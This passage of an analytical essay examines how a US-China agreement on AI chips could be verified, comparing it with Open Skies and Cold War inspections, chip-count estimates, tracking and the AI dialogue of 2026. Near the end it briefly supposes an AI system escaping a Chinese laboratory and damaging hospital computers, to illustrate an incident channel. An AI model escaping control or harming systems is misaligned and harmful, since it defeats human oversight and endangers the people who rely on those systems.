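| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% |

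Without a treaty, past errors in counting chips would soon matter little. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts worldwide growth at about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, today's chips, including any that analysts had missed, would make up less than a tenth of total computing capacity in two years. If a treaty stopped production, the total would no longer grow, and the missed chips would remain important until they wore out or became obsolete.

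How dangerous hidden chips would be depends on the purpose of the cuts. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents for the leading chip designers' total sales, and Tao quotes another that gives the United States about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Together, these would give the United States about 14 million. If China has 1.8 million and hides 5 per cent of them before both countries cut by 90 per cent, it keeps 261,000 instead of 180,000. The United States still has 1.4 million, more than five times as many. But the extra 81,000 is as much computing power as Cottier and Bye found at Horinger, and it might be enough to defeat a treaty meant to stop anyone from training a powerful new model. CSIS similarly argues that, in the race between the two countries, national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading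 laboratory.

If a treaty set equal ceilings, Chinese negotiators would have at least as much reason to worry about cheating as their American counterparts. Suppose both countries agree to keep no more than 500,000 H100-equivalents, but each also hides 5 per cent of its original stock. China would end up with 590,000 and the United States with 1.2 million. Inspectors would have to miss less than 0.7 per cent of the American stock to keep the number of hidden American chips down to China's. Public records are far less accurate than that. American openness would help Chinese inspectors find most of the chips, but the stock is so large that a small gap in the records could hide more chips than the gap in China's.

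Chinese secrecy will matter more if China's industry grows. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. For 2030, its estimate is 12 to 18 million, assuming Chinese memory production expands very fast. The 6 million gap between those figures is nearly seven times Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026.

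American analysts may also have less evidence by then. They could estimate Huawei's recent production partly because it depended on dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and the foreign suppliers kept records. Epoch AI expects the foreign memory stockpile to run out in 2026. As Chinese factories replace those suppliers, the records will increasingly be in China. Huawei is privately owned, but some of its smaller rivals plan to sell shares to the public, and their prospectuses should reveal more about their sales.

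## How far the Open Skies parallel holds for AI chips

Suppose the United States and China told each other exactly how many AI chips they had. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power. Suppose also that Chinese analysts can already place the US total within 20 per cent of 14 million, or between 11.2 and 16.8 million.

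In absolute terms, Beijing would learn more, because its uncertainty about the American total spans 5.6 million H100-equivalents, while Washington's uncertainty about the Chinese total spans only 3 million. But both governments mainly want to know how they compare. Uncertainty about the Chinese total puts the American lead between about 3 to 1 and 8 to 1, while uncertainty about the American total puts it between 4 to 1 and 6 to 1. Knowing the Chinese total would therefore narrow the range more, just as photographs of the Soviet Union would have revealed more than photographs of the United States in 1955.

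### A target list for export controls

Soviet leaders feared that Open Skies flights would identify targets for American bombers. Chinese officials could have a similar fear about inspections of their chip factories. An inspector who spent a week in one might learn which foreign machines it depended on, how many of its chips failed and which parts it was short of. American officials could then immediately restrict exports of those machines and parts, whereas they could use a list of bombing targets only in a war.

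China may also want to hide weakness, as Khrushchev apparently did. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while the country tried to build its own chips. The low orders are weak evidence that China is behind, since its companies would also order few H200s if domestic chips were good enough.

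The Chinese government's interest in secrecy is less obvious than Khrushchev's was. If inspectors found that China's chip factories were doing badly, American officials would conclude that export controls were working and keep them. If the factories were doing well, they might either tighten the controls or give up on them. A government that can't predict the reaction may prefer to keep inspectors out.

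### The summons of Nvidia

Chinese officials have already treated chip monitoring as possible espionage. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, the weakened chip it sold to Chinese customers. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that outsiders could track H20s and turn them off remotely. It demanded that Nvidia explain the chips' "backdoor safety risks" (a backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

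Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in its complaint, apparently referring to a bill called the Chip Security Act. The regulator also claimed that American AI experts had revealed "mature" tracking and shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator asked the company for proof as well as an explanation.

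A chip can be tracked without giving anyone the power to switch it off. In the simplest method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. The exchange doesn't reveal the chip's exact address or what it is computing.

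The Chinese complaint still had some technical basis. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, pointed out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip after it leaves the factory, except perhaps by destroying it. Even if Nvidia was telling the truth, it may not have been able to prove it.

The tracking would also be one-sided. Open Skies would have let Soviet crews photograph American territory, but the Chip Security Act would let Washington locate exported chips without giving Beijing any information about chips in the United States. The regulator probably also had a motive besides security, since a warning about American backdoors encourages Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

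In July 2026, Beijing denounced a plan in Congress to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chip Security Act was still part of the negotiations over that bill in mid-November, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of detecting whether smugglers had diverted an exported chip. The department could choose timed replies, "periodic" audits at the buyer's premises, or other methods.

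Rehman objects that chip owners who know when auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Crews flying under the Treaty on Open Skies had the same problem, and a rack of chips is easier to move than a missile launcher.

### Chips in other people's countries

In 1955 Bulganin complained that Open Skies left out American bases abroad. In 2026 it was American officials who worried about equipment in third countries, because Chinese companies rented so much computing power there. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August an American agency was mapping how they did this legally, after the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. In November, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue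 outside China.

The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) adds that data centres anywhere in the world will need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its laws in other countries.

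Soviet inspectors would have needed permission from Britain or Turkey to examine American bombers based there, but the American government can require a Malaysian data centre to hand over records as a condition of a licence, without asking China. Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate, at about a million H100-equivalents, and such a requirement could make them one of the best documented. But Chinese companies that lose their rented chips will probably use more Chinese ones at home, where American analysts can see much less.

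Chips on American territory are also hard to classify by country, because some have Chinese owners. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers were Chinese-owned.

### Records that nobody had in 1955

TSMC in Taiwan and the South Korean memory makers have records of the parts they supplied for American AI chips and, to a lesser extent, for Huawei's. With their help, inspectors could check a country's declaration of its chips against those deliveries. No foreign company had similar records of Soviet bomber production, and the negotiators in Vienna had none for checking the number of Soviet and Polish soldiers.

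Beijing might not trust those records, because South Korea is an American ally and Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, depends on American arms. The suppliers would also have to agree to disclose their records, and their customers would object.

Sales records also don't track chips after the sale. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that both companies had empty offices and unknown addresses, so even an accurate invoice made out to either would not show where the chips went.

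Gaps in the published American figures limit how far they would reassure Beijing. Nvidia publishes its accounts for investors, who care more about revenue than about the serial numbers of chips. A Chinese analyst can use satellite pictures to confirm that an American data centre exists, but can't count the chips inside it. A suspicious analyst will also wonder what the American armed forces have bought secretly.

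### Data centres or factories

In 1951 the CIA's analysts warned that Soviet inspectors might learn American research and manufacturing methods. AI companies now hold the most valuable secrets of this kind. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what an inspector might learn while checking a single training run, including how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

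American laboratories are ahead and have the larger data centres, so the United States would probably lose more than China from inspections of how those centres are used. China would probably lose more from inspections of chip factories.

| Place inspected | What the United States might reveal | What China might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Training methods, AI models, classified work | Smuggling routes, classified work, less advanced training methods |
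| Chip factories | Chip designs, and the manufacturing methods of Taiwanese and South Korean partners | Output, failure rates, shortages, dependence on foreign machines |

If inspectors recorded the serial numbers of smuggled chips, Nvidia could look up the first buyers, and American prosecutors could start with them. Negotiators could offer an amnesty, though members of Congress who want stricter controls would probably oppose it.

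How much secrecy the United States would lose depends on what inspectors have to find out. They could count chips while the machines were switched off and learn nothing about the models that run on them. To check that nobody was training a forbidden model, they would need evidence of what the chips were computing. An agreement limiting the number of chips would therefore expose much less of what American companies want to protect than one limiting how the chips are used.

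It would help China less. Inspectors could stand at the gate of a Chinese factory and count the chips that came out, much as American inspectors checked missiles leaving the Soviet factory. But Huawei's output is itself a secret, and the count would reveal it even if the factory were honest and inspectors saw nothing else.

One way round this is to check only whether the total is within a limit. If the agreement allowed 500,000 chips a year, the two governments could design a sealed device that added up the numbers from every gate and showed only "yes" or "no". The United States would learn whether China had kept to the limit, but not whether it had made 490,000 chips or 90,000.

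### Who would carry the burden

The Oxford report approaches the problem mainly by trying to reduce what inspection reveals. Harack and colleagues describe the following procedure for checking what a data centre has been doing:

1. Equipment in the chips or the network records a short code for each piece of data and software. The code fixes what the data was without revealing it.
2. The operator later takes the real data and software to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
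3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code, then run whatever tests the agreement requires.
4. Inspectors receive only the results.

Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable in this way. They note that the choice of which stage of AI work to regulate determines which institutions pay for compliance. By that reasoning, rules on training would fall mainly on the United States as long as its laboratories do most of the largest training runs. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections would be less likely to expose it. Either government could do this without an agreement.

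*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks on anyone using thousands of chips for months, so that if one fails the others may still work. Three rely on equipment: security features in the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff who agree to interviews, and spies.

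The verification layers that rely on people would probably work better against the United States. An American engineer who finds a secret data centre can go to a newspaper or Congress, whereas a Chinese engineer would risk prison. Baker and colleagues admit that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people share a secret and how loyal those people are, and they discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

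The equipment could be fairer to both sides if both had vetted it, although neither would easily trust security features built into the other's chips. Baker and colleagues therefore see an advantage in separate devices that technicians could attach to existing machines. But much of that equipment doesn't exist yet, so if the two governments reached an agreement in a hurry, they would have to rely on checks such as whistleblower programmes, which could start fairly soon but suit a closed country best.

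One draft treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI would start by monitoring chip production. Inspectors would watch the factories that make memory and processor dies, the later steps up to server assembly, and the supply of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. American-designed chips depend on few enough suppliers to make this practical. It would be harder in China as Huawei's suppliers multiply.

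The draft would normally let members sell AI chips to one another, but it has no such presumption for the machines that make them. Chips last a few years, but a country that joined, built factories and then left could keep making chips for much longer. This restriction would affect China more than the United States, whose partners already own such factories. In return, China could buy chips that it cannot now buy under American law. Bundy found that nobody in the 1950s was looking for this kind of balancing incentive.

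Daley considers an agreement under which both countries would declare large training runs in advance. He thinks they would accept it only if neither expected a small lead to last, because a country that believed being first would give it a lasting advantage would have little reason to warn its rival. By his argument, the leader would be the reluctant country, whereas in 1955 it was the country with more to hide. The United States is both the more open country and the leader in AI, so it might refuse even though it would learn more about chips from an exchange than its rival would.

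### Why better monitoring can prevent agreement

Daley's remedy for unwanted disclosure is what he calls filterability. Monitoring is filterable if inspectors can get the evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He doesn't expect a government to accept an inspector's promise to ignore other information. He calls it conjecture whether anyone could make monitoring of large data centres filterable against a determined state.

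Suppose a laboratory reports each month what share of its chips is in use. A single report reveals almost nothing, but after a year an analyst could see when the laboratory trained large models and how long each run took. With electricity data, satellite pictures and job advertisements as well, the analyst might be able to predict when to expect the next model. The analyst could also keep the reports and analyze them again in five years with better software.

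AI systems are good at combining evidence like this, so Daley expects them to make monitoring more effective and more alarming. A government that fears such analysis will release less data. Its rival will then become more suspicious and ask for more access, and politicians who dislike the agreement will cite the remaining doubt against it. He concludes that a "technically stronger monitor" can make a deal harder to reach.

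Coe and Vaynman's model allows for this result. In the earlier worked example, a deal became impossible once access revealed too much about other matters. Better analysis could reveal that much even if inspectors saw no more than before.

The X-ray machine at the Soviet missile factory made an agreement easier, but a program that combines every available source could make one harder. Governments can use such programs on satellite pictures and published records even without a treaty, so a country that refuses to sign would avoid only part of the exposure. This weakens Daley's warning more for the United States, which already publishes so much, than for China.

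### Cold War remedies, applied to chips

American and Soviet negotiators spent years trying to match inspection zones. The United States and China could exchange access to equal amounts of computing power or to equal shares of their totals. If each opened 10 per cent, the United States would open about 1.4 million H100-equivalents and China, counting only chips on its own territory, about 180,000. If each opened 180,000, China would open 10 per cent but the United States only 1.3 per cent. They would be repeating the quarrel over Siberia. Chips are also much easier to move out of an inspection zone than air bases.

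A smaller exchange might be more useful at first. Each country could open one ordinary commercial data centre where inspectors could practise counting chips, much like the test areas American negotiators suggested in 1956. Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later built into the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. Trials in the data centres would show what each method reveals by accident, though they would not find hidden chips.

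Unilateral observation needs no exchange, but the two governments could copy the SALT I promise not to interfere with it. They might agree, for example, not to hide a data centre's cooling equipment under a false roof. This would help analysts find large working sites, but not chips in storage. It also would not replace the evidence that American analysts will lose as China drops its foreign suppliers.

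Under a system of declarations and narrow inspections, the two sides would exchange lists of their data centres and the number of chips in each. Chinese officials might see their list as another catalogue of targets, but they could seal it with the same kind of code as in the Oxford report. Inspectors would pick entries at random, and China would reveal only those. If a satellite found a suspicious building, China would have to show that it was on the list. Nobody could add a site afterwards, because the codes would have fixed every entry.

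The method would fail if the chips were somewhere that neither the list nor a satellite revealed. China could also declare a false total that fitted outside estimates, as the Warsaw Pact could have done with its tanks in 1989. Because ChinaTalk's range is wide, China would have far more room to do this than the Pact had.

The Treaty on Open Skies gave all its members access to the same photographs. A chip agreement could give every member the same inspection results and supplier records, which would help countries such as Malaysia that host other people's chips and have few ways of checking what their tenants tell them. But China would worry, as Russia did in 2020, that other members would pass everything to Washington. American officials could promise not to use the data for export controls, but it would be hard to tell whether they had kept the promise, because they could always say a new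 restriction was based on something else.

### The talks of late 2026

American and Chinese diplomats were discussing other matters. On 26 September, just after Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for AI-related incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

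*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Because the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step to reduce misunderstandings) rather than arms control.

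An incident channel works more like the hotlines of the Cold War than like Open Skies. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and damaged hospital computers in Ohio, Chinese officials could tell Washington that it was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But American officials would learn only what Beijing chose to report about the accident, and they would still not know how many chips the laboratory had.

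Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

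Bessent announced the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Nobody outside a command post can easily tell whether an officer or a program approved an attack, and Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons among the hardest to verify. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In Shenzhen, unlike in Geneva in 1955, the American president was the one resisting common rules. Xi called for cooperation but committed himself to little, since he had not publicly offered to let foreigners count Chinese chips. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, as Daley would expect a leader to do.
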